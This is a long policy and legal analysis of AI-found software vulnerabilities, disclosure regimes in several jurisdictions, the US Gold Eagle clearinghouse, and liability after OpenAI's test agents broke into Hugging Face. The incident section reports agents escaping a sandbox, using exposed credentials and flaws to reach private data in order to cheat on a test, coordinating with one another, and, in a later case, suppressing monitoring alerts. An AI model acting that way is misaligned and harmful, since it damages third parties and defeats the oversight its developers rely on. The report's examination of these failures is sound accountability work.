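IAPS, a think tank, points out that the order also leaves open which factors decide the threshold and how much of this the public will learn. The UK institute, by contrast, publishes the type of network a model was tested on, how many attempts and tokens it was given, whether anyone was defending the network, and how often the model succeeded, but not the solutions. A similar account of Kimi K3 carries CAISI's name and is based partly on private tests.

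American officials could describe the classified benchmark in similar terms and state the pass mark. A developer might then aim just below the mark, but it would have to do so on tasks it had never seen. Outsiders could at least argue about whether the budget was realistic and the pass mark sensible. The order's text in the Federal Register already lets officials share assessments with researchers, so they could begin without a new order.

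## Must developers report the software flaws their models find?

No law in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China imposes a general duty on AI developers to report the flaws their models find in other people's software. The binding rules mostly apply to whoever makes the flawed product. If Claude finds a flaw in an operating system that Anthropic doesn't sell, Anthropic can generally decide whether to tell anyone.

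| Jurisdiction | Who has the main duty | What they must do | Flaws a model finds in someone else's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody, under general law | Nothing | Reporting is voluntary |
| European Union | Makers of hardware and software products | Report flaws in their own products that attackers are exploiting, starting within 24 hours | Reporting is voluntary, except for components of the developer's own products from December 2027 |
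| United Kingdom | Makers of consumer devices that connect to a network | Publish a contact for people who find flaws | Reporting is voluntary |
| China | Makers of network products | Report flaws in their own products to the state within two days | The state encourages reporting and restricts sharing abroad |

### How coordinated disclosure works

Most finders follow coordinated disclosure, a custom that security researchers developed long before AI models could find flaws. It usually has five steps:

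1. The finder reproduces the flaw and writes a report with enough evidence for someone else to confirm it.
2. The finder sends the report privately to the software's maker. If the flaw affects many products or the maker doesn't answer, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help.
3. The maker confirms the flaw, judges how severe it is and obtains a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
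4. The maker writes and tests a patch while the finder stays silent, commonly for up to 90 days.
5. The maker releases the patch with a short warning. The finder publishes the technical details then or a few weeks later.

Without a deadline, a maker might never fix the flaw. The wait before publishing details gives users time to install the patch. It protects them less than it used to, because attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed, and AI models are good at that.

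### What changes when one model finds thousands?

The custom depends on people on both sides being able to spend days on each flaw. When a model finds thousands of flaws, almost every step becomes harder, starting with checking that each flaw is real. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving large numbers of convincing AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

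The best models are now much more accurate. In a May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic said that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview rated as high or critical severity and confirmed that 1,587 of them, about 91%, were real. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, calls the worry about validation "probably a bit outdated" in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). But the reviewers confirmed only 1,094 of the 1,752 as high or critical severity. Maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first, so a real flaw with an inflated rating can still delay a more urgent repair.

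Duplicate reports are another problem. If three companies scan the same library with similar models, its maintainers may receive three differently worded reports of the same flaw and have to work out that one patch resolves them all. Duplicates also suggest that a criminal with a comparable model could find the flaw independently, so keeping it secret for 90 days is riskier than it was when finding one took an expert months.

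After a flaw is reported, someone has to write a patch. Two volunteers who each give a free software project one day a week, and who need a day per flaw, can fix about 26 flaws in 90 days. If a developer sends them 100 reports at once, about 74 will reach the deadline without a fix, even if the volunteers do no other work on the project.

Real counts show a similar gap. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers of free software, who had patched 75. This was partly because many of the reports were only weeks old, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down. Organisations with paid staff can handle a large number of reports much more easily. Mozilla's engineers, for example, fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in a single version of Firefox in April.

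Users can also be slow to install a finished patch. The ratings agency Moody's found in October that flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the security firm Mandiant said in March that exploits were appearing an average of seven days before patches. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that attackers can use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes.

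### Developers' own policies

The law leaves this to developers' own policies. Anthropic's 135 days include 90 for the maintainers to issue a fix and up to 45 more before it publishes details. OpenAI's 2025 policy on flaws it finds in others' software set no fixed timetable. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, also allows 90 days for a fix, plus 30 for users to install it if it arrives in time. Since July 2025 it has also named the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

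An open-ended timetable gives overworked volunteers time to fix a flaw, but it also lets negligent companies stall. Project Zero's early announcement helps other firms that use the affected product to prepare. Attackers also learn from it which product to search with their own models, a bigger risk now that a search can take only hours.

For thousands of flaws, a sensible policy would probably be to report the worst first, at a pace the maintainer can handle. Each report could also include a suggested patch. The finder would still need a deadline for companies that could fix a flaw but choose not to.

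### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The US government's answer to the volume of reports is a clearinghouse, a central place for receiving, sorting and passing on flaws. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form one in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, as the Federal Register text puts it. Its tasks are to:

- coordinate scanning, so that several organisations don't search the same code without knowing it;
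- discover flaws and validate them;
- decide which repairs are most urgent, coordinate them and help distribute the patches.

The administration launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. Reports enter through VINCE, an online system that the CERT Coordination Center already used for coordinated disclosure. Software then checks each report, looks for duplicates and ranks it, and the centre's analysts can take it to the maker of the affected product. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, says Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programmes or the separate channels for reporting an attack in progress.

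AI developers don't have to report software flaws to Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) finds no mandatory reporting or licensing in the scheme. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as coordinating repairs rather than ordering companies to make them.

Gold Eagle's progress is hard to judge. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the programme was already taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive still could not tell how much it would help. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, saw value in removing false and duplicate reports before they reach maintainers. But she said the CERT Coordination Center lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait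 for weeks or months. She urged the Treasury to record a baseline so that people could later tell whether the programme had worked.

She and others also objected to putting the Treasury in charge. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which helps explain the choice, but researchers and software makers have spent years building trust with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor would rather restore CISA's staff, and says the private sector is already coordinating reports well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have each launched a coordination project. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell security, so they have some interest in a modest government role. Still, their point that most finders will report flaws directly to the software's maker is hard to dispute.

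A company may also hesitate to report a flaw because the report can be used against it. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that sending flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. If a bank reported a hole in its payment software, took two months to fix it and was robbed in the meantime, the report would be good evidence that the bank knew about the hole.

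The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection against such claims for sharing "cyber threat indicators", which include information needed to identify a security vulnerability. But the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes an official who said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that contracts with participants could fill some of the gap. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, wants stronger statutory protection for companies that report voluntarily, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

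### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has binding deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, a company that makes a "product with digital elements", such as a router, a phone app or an accounting program, has had to report any vulnerability in it that attackers are actively exploiting. The company must send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation;
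- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of it;
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products sold before it began. The act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but this provision applies only from December 2027.

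An AI developer can be a product maker under this act. If OpenAI sells a desktop coding tool in Germany and criminals exploit a flaw in it, OpenAI must report the flaw. The servers behind the tool can count as part of the product if the tool can't work without them. A chatbot that people use only through a web browser is more likely to fall outside the act.

But the 24-hour reporting deadline rarely applies to flaws a model finds. It covers only flaws in the company's own product that attackers are already exploiting. Most of the flaws Mythos Preview found were in other people's software, and nobody was known to be exploiting them. A developer would not have to report such flaws under this part of the act, however many it found.

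The act will come closer to such a duty from 11 December 2027, when a maker that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, including free software, must report it to whoever maintains the component, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. If Anthropic's model finds a flaw in a compression library that Anthropic ships inside its desktop app, Anthropic will have to tell the library's maintainers, but it won't have to tell anyone about an identical flaw in a library it doesn't use. That distinction makes sense for product safety, since a maker is responsible for what it sells, but it has little to do with how dangerous the flaw is.

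### China's 2021 rules

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since 1 September 2021, are broader than the EU's because they apply even to flaws that haven't been used in an attack. A maker that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, usually long before it has a patch. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, the maker must also notify that supplier immediately.

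A Chinese AI developer that sells software has these duties for its own products. If its model finds a flaw in someone else's product, the rules encourage the developer to report it to the state but don't require it to. The developer generally may not publish the flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or individual other than the maker. So if Moonshot's Kimi K3 found a flaw in an American company's firewall, Moonshot could tell that company but not Gold Eagle.

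In practice, companies can feel obliged to follow the encouragement. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free logging tool used worldwide, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the tool. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure. The following month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. A Chinese AI laboratory would surely take this into account when deciding whom to tell about a serious flaw.

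### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. Two flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The researchers told PHP's security team privately. In *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, Sabin (2026) calls the finding one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI to date.

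No law required the researchers to report it, but up to this point coordinated disclosure had worked as intended. PHP's team scheduled the patches and the announcement for 2 pm GMT on 21 October. On 20 October a user of the forum Hacker News posted the CVE identifiers and claimed that the flaws affected versions as old as PHP 5. Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that the post gave the wrong release date and overstated the official severity score. Even so, attackers could learn from it what to look for in PHP's source code, which anyone can read.

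Cybersecurity authorities in the EU and the UK told organisations to prepare to patch. The EU's response team advised those who couldn't patch immediately to consider taking their applications off the public internet. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, stresses that these restrictions were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

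The attacks began before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the forum post and four days before the patches. OpenAI says frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did, which may well be true, since the researchers had already reported them by then. But secrecy had failed before the public leak, because somebody else knew enough to try an attack. That person had either found the flaws independently or heard about them from someone working on the fix.

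PHP released fixes for four version lines, the oldest being 8.2. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers run outdated versions and that mass activity began shortly after the release. Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers but no mass exploitation of real ones. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published the same day, describes a further flaw that could let attackers run code. PHP planned no emergency patch for it.

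The EU's reporting duty had applied for just over five weeks, but it had little effect in this case. The act mostly exempts free software that nobody sells. A company selling a web-shop appliance that contains PHP would have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of getting reliable evidence that an attacker had exploited the flaw in its product. A failed attempt would probably not have triggered the duty. In China, a maker of the same appliance would have had to report the flaw within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone had exploited it.

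A law requiring AI developers to tell software makers about the flaws their models find would have changed nothing, because the researchers did that anyway. Requiring them to tell a government too might have given hospitals and banks an earlier warning, but it would also have given more people information that was already leaking.

### Could a government keep the flaws for itself?

Intelligence agencies use zero-days to break into foreign computers, so they have a reason to want flaws left unpatched. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its exploit. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the stolen exploit against computers that still lacked the patch, including many in British hospitals.

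The Treasury had to consult the NSA, among other agencies, in setting up Gold Eagle, and section 2(d) does not ban using reported flaws for spying. The US government has an internal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh whether to tell a maker about a flaw, but the charter published in 2017 allows them to keep it secret.

The best reply is that a flaw reported for repair is of little use for attacks. If the finder has also told the software's maker, a patch is on its way and an agency can't stop it by staying silent. Gold Eagle's reports go into a system built to notify makers, and an agency with a model as good as Mythos can find plenty of flaws on its own. This reply is convincing for flaws that get fixed quickly, but weaker for those that wait months for a patch or are in old hospital equipment that nobody will ever patch. A written rule requiring Gold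 Eagle to pass every confirmed flaw to its maker within a set time, and barring agencies from using it in the meantime, would address much of the worry.

In 2023, dozens of security experts warned that a draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would give many government agencies access to a running list of unpatched flaws. The final act still requires early reports, but only for flaws that attackers are already using, which an agency's adversaries may also know about. In exceptional cases, a national response team can also delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries.

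China's rules are more worrying on this point because they cover flaws nobody has exploited yet and set a reporting deadline that usually falls before a patch is ready. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers using more zero-days. It had no direct proof, and the hackers could also have found more flaws on their own.

Even if a government handles flaw reports honestly, they can be stolen. Moussouris warns that a central store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries", who could break into one database instead of a thousand software projects. Gold Eagle could reduce that risk by deleting the technical details once a software maker confirms receipt, and by leaving the most dangerous exploits with the people who found them.

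## What does the law say when a model breaks into someone's system?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. A person who did the same would almost certainly face federal charges. But liability under the main US hacking statute depends on intent, and nobody at OpenAI had asked for the intrusion. A negligence claim fits the facts better, although it might not recover much money. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the intrusion to any authority.

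### What the agents did

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes as 898 problems built from real software flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it runs such tests without the safeguards on its commercial products, so that the results reflect everything a model can do. It meant to isolate the agents from the public internet.

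On 8 July they reached the internet anyway. Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test problems and looked for them there. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public places. Between 11 and 13 July they combined these credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to get deeper inside. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. One agent altered a private repository, but the change never reached any released software.

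Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents seem to have broken in to cheat on a test. That motive matters for the criminal law, though the agents still copied people's private files.

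The tests were not fully isolated, because some research tasks needed outside software and OpenAI allowed limited connections for them. After the incident, it initially blocked all outgoing connections from such tasks. Monitoring was also weaker than on OpenAI's products. The guardrails it uses in production weren't running during the tests, and the company concluded that they would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

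Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with catching it. The company shut the intruders out on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It also told law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had affected its data.

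Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, writes that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's report gives a different sequence. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity inside its systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. The two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced it on 21 July. Even by this account, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had escaped.

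### Whose models were they?

Press accounts disagree about whose models broke into Hugging Face. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) attributes the intrusion to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, while OpenAI attributes it only to two of its own models. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the intrusion. A test version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the version on sale, did the rest.

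OpenAI's account is more reliable on this point. A company has little reason to take the blame for a rival's attack, and other evidence supports its account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in its own agents' files, and Hugging Face's investigators had independently found the name of an OpenAI server. Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems in separate incidents, which may explain the confusion.

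Those incidents were part of a much longer list. Anthropic disclosed three break-outs from its test environments, and in December Johnson named Google and Meta among the other companies whose models had carried out hacks in the previous six months. OpenAI has the longest public record of such incidents. Stanciuc reports that California's complaint against the company describes earlier cases involving the software package distributor RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, as well as agents that took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and according to the state, some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

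### Was it a federal crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Its most relevant offence, obtaining information from a computer without authorisation, has four elements.

| What prosecutors must prove | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| The computer was a "protected" one, which includes nearly any computer on the internet | Yes |
| Someone accessed it without authorisation | Yes: the agents used strangers' credentials and security flaws |
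| The access yielded information | Yes: the agents copied private code and data |
| The defendant accessed it intentionally | Doubtful: nobody at OpenAI requested the access or is known to have been aware of it at the time |

Prosecutors would also have to attribute the agents' conduct to OpenAI. A company can normally be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf, and the employee's intent then counts as the company's. If a criminal uses ordinary software to break in, the software is a tool and the criminal's own intent is enough. An AI agent that chooses its own target fits neither pattern, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person whose intent could count as the company's, and it isn't simply carrying out someone else's plan.

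Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, tried to get around this problem at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) hearing on 30 September. He proposed replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the incident, which he said would then read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". This is a good argument that the conduct was serious, but a weak one for convicting OpenAI under the current act, because the substitution adds the human intent that prosecutors lack.

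Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, who used to run the department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, said he would not look to the CFAA, as it now stands, for these cases. The department could relax its policy without Congress, but the word "intentionally" is in the statute, which only Congress can amend.

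Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. The first company whose agents hacked somebody could honestly say it hadn't known they would. After a second, third or fourth case, Kajunju argues, a developer knows what its models can do, so another intrusion is at least knowing.

This argument has some force against a company that lost control of its agents more than 80 times. However, running a test while aware that an agent might escape sounds more like recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The CFAA punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they accessed the computer intentionally. A prosecutor could reply that a company running enough tests is practically certain to hack someone eventually. Courts would probably hesitate to convict on that basis if nobody could have predicted who would be hacked or when.

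The timing would also make a prosecution difficult. On 27 June, OpenAI staff found agents misusing one of its internal systems and decided the test could continue. That looks bad, but the system belonged to OpenAI. The case would be much stronger if someone had made the same decision on 12 July knowing that the agents were inside Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's records, its first alert about the later activity came on 19 July, after the agents had lost their access.

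A rule based on knowledge unfortunately favors developers that barely watch their agents, because they can say they never knew about an intrusion. A developer that watches its agents closely will find out while the intrusion is happening, and will then have to stop it or risk prosecution.

Hugging Face could bring its own civil suit under the CFAA if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000 within a year, which seems likely. It would have to prove intent. Arguing that OpenAI had designed its model carelessly wouldn't be enough, because the act excludes negligent software design from the civil claims it allows.

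### California's hacking law

California's computer crime law, section 502 of its Penal Code, may be easier to use. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" someone else's computer system. The quoted phrase fits a developer whose AI agents did the hacking.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under this theory on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

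LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under that section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", so OpenAI can't use that argument about the agents.

But a plaintiff still has to prove knowledge, which is an element of a section 502 claim. OpenAI could accept full responsibility for its agents' actions and still deny that it knowingly caused anyone to access Hugging Face. The court would then have to decide whether knowing about the earlier escapes is enough, much as a federal court would under Kajunju's argument. If it is, section 502 could become a serious threat to any developer with a history of such incidents.

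LASST also has a problem because the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. Section 502 lets owners and lessees of the affected computers or data sue if they suffered a loss, and section 1714.46 refers to harm "to the plaintiff". OpenAI may well ask the court to dismiss the case on that ground before considering the question of knowledge.

### Was OpenAI negligent?

A plaintiff can win a negligence claim without proving intent, but must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. California imposes a general duty to avoid carelessly injuring others, and a company testing a model's ability to break into computers can easily foresee whom it might injure.

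The evidence of carelessness comes mainly from OpenAI's own report, which describes two months of warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | One used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file | Its report describes no response at the time |
| 26 May | Some got onto the internet without permission; others used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face | An internal team noticed some of the unauthorised internet access |
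| 27 June | ExploitGym agents probed OpenAI's research network and left messages for one another | Responders traced the activity to the test and let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Their activity knocked out an internal system, over which they had gained administrator control | Staff shut it down, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI didn't notice until later |

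OpenAI's best defence is that on 5 and 6 July it fixed the weaknesses it knew about and reported the flaw to the affected software's maker, which is proper coordinated disclosure. The agents then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw. Courts don't generally expect companies to patch flaws they don't know about.

That defence is weaker for OpenAI than for almost any other kind of company, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit unknown flaws and so had strong reason to expect them to find one in the test environment. It had also just watched them take over an internal system. Cutting off outside connections completely, or pausing for longer than a day or so, would have delayed some research but prevented the intrusion. OpenAI later blocked those connections, on 20 July. Courts generally don't accept a later fix as proof of earlier carelessness, but a plaintiff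 could use it to show that the precaution had been feasible.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It also says the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another. A jury might hold that explanation against OpenAI, because lower-level employees had seen the warnings and a careful company would have passed them on to its leaders.

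OpenAI could also argue that other leading laboratories have had similar failures. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a court can find a whole industry careless. Hugging Face's own flaws and the users who left credentials in public could reduce what OpenAI would have to pay without excusing it altogether.

Loss is the harder part of the claim. Hugging Face had to investigate the breach, hire forensic specialists and replace credentials. California courts usually refuse to award negligence damages for financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property by tampering with its servers, but a judge might see the bill as an ordinary business expense. Users whose private datasets the agents copied would struggle to put a price on the harm. A careless developer can therefore owe very little for a serious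 breach.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the Hugging Face intrusion probably wasn't one because it didn't meet the law's harm conditions. The research model was very likely a frontier model under the law, even though OpenAI never meant to release it, because it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, nobody stole the model's weights, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI clearly lost control of the agents, but that counts only if someone is hurt or killed, and nobody has reported any injuries.

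The remaining item, on deception, requires a materially higher catastrophic risk and excludes tests designed to provoke deception. ExploitGym tested hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. However, defeating a technical barrier isn't obviously the same as deceiving the people who put it there.

A later discovery fits the deception item more closely. According to California's complaint, as quoted by Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. An agent that hides an alert keeps information from its developer, and these agents were doing ordinary work. Whether OpenAI had to report that behaviour would depend mostly on how dangerous it was.

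Congress passed a broader reporting duty in 2022, but it starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act will then require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, still described the act as unimplemented on 2 December 2026. The act therefore did not require either company to report in July.

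Even with the rule in force, the act would require the victim of an attack to report it, not the source. Hugging Face would therefore have had to file a report if it met the rule's criteria for size and sector. If it had reasonably believed on 13 July that a substantial incident had occurred, its deadline would have been 16 July, the day it told the public anyway. OpenAI might have had to report the takeover of its own internal systems, and CISA would then have learned on about 8 July that OpenAI's agents were out of control. But a lawyer could argue that a company's own software, running on its own machines during its own test, isn't the kind of intruder Congress had in mind.

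A victim's report is also less useful than the developer's. On 16 July, Hugging Face could describe what the attacker had done but couldn't identify the attacker, while OpenAI had the logs that would have explained the attack. Neither SB 53 nor the federal act clearly requires a developer to tell the victim that its model was responsible.

### Investigations so far

The House cybersecurity panel asked Sam Altman for a briefing on 3 August, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena that month. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded answers from OpenAI. The announcement wrongly describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, which OpenAI used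 only for internal research.

California has gone furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. According to Stanciuc, the state subpoenaed OpenAI in September and complains that it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. The unfair competition claim avoids the problem of intent that a federal prosecutor would face. To win on its allegation of deception, the state must show that OpenAI misled people about its testing, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted to hack Hugging Face.

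Hugging Face's report to law enforcement hasn't led to any publicly announced charges against OpenAI or its employees. That isn't surprising, because intent is hard to prove.

### The House hearing of 2 December

Two House subcommittees discussed this question at the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) hearing. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress writes new ones. He pointed to the laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers. He also warned that if a regulation takes two or three years to develop, the technology may have changed by then.

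Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued this position most persuasively. According to Johnson's account of the hearing, he rejected the idea that the agents had simply gone rogue, saying "People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives". The law can require those people to take reasonable care. Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wants the agency to investigate developers' security under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices.

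The FTC has used section 5 for years against companies that protected their customers' data badly. Applying it to a developer that exposed another company's customers would be new, but not outlandish. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can negotiate or impose an order that controls the company's conduct for many years. For a laboratory that keeps losing control of its agents, an order requiring better containment could be more useful than a fine.

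Democrats on the committee wanted new duties. Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida said that companies building models capable of such breaches must secure the systems they run, and can't excuse security gaps by calling the models too strong to control. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Congress to require pre-release tests for dangerous hacking ability, reports of serious incidents, and access for independent evaluators. Leiserson also called for more incident reporting. He said that without the 2022 act, the government hears about private-sector incidents only "in some soda straw way".

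The law on unauthorised access is the weakest of Burlison's examples for his side, because the CFAA's intent requirement is the main obstacle to using it here. Chilson's case is much stronger, since negligence law and section 5 both deal with careless decisions by people. But even he told the subcommittees that if current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm, regulators could consider "a clearly defined duty to reasonably mitigate grave risks". He and Frost therefore disagree mostly about whether to wait for evidence that current law has failed.

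Existing law has a clearer gap on reporting. A negligence suit or an FTC order comes months or years after an intrusion, and only if somebody knows whom to blame. For a week after it shut the agents out, Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible. A duty to notify the victim and the government promptly would address that gap and wouldn't depend on predicting how the technology will change.

Plummer's proposal to test models before release would have helped less in this case. OpenAI didn't plan to release the model that carried out most of the intrusion, and the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them for dangerous hacking ability.

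Burlison's complaint about speed is harder to dismiss, because companies still don't have to file reports under the 2022 reporting act more than four years after it became law.

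## How do the EU, the UK and China handle the same risk?

No American statute clearly required OpenAI to tell an authority that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act comes much closer to requiring it. The act makes developers of the most powerful models deal with a short list of named dangers, including help with cyberattacks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. Britain has no comparable statute, but its strong testing body works with developers by agreement. China has binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public, but they mostly concern what a chatbot may tell people.

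| | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test hacking ability before release | Required for the most powerful models | Voluntary | No specific test; many public services need a general security assessment |
| Protect the weights | Required for the most powerful models | Voluntary code | Only under general network security duties |
| Report a break-in by the developer's own model | Within five days, under a code that most large developers have signed | No specific duty | No specific duty |
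| Highest fine under these rules | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) |

### The four duties in Article 55

The EU's AI Act has fairly light rules for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public safety or security. The act presumes that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. It has no revenue condition, so a heavily funded start-up whose revenue is too low for most of California's SB 53 to apply would still have to meet all the EU duties.

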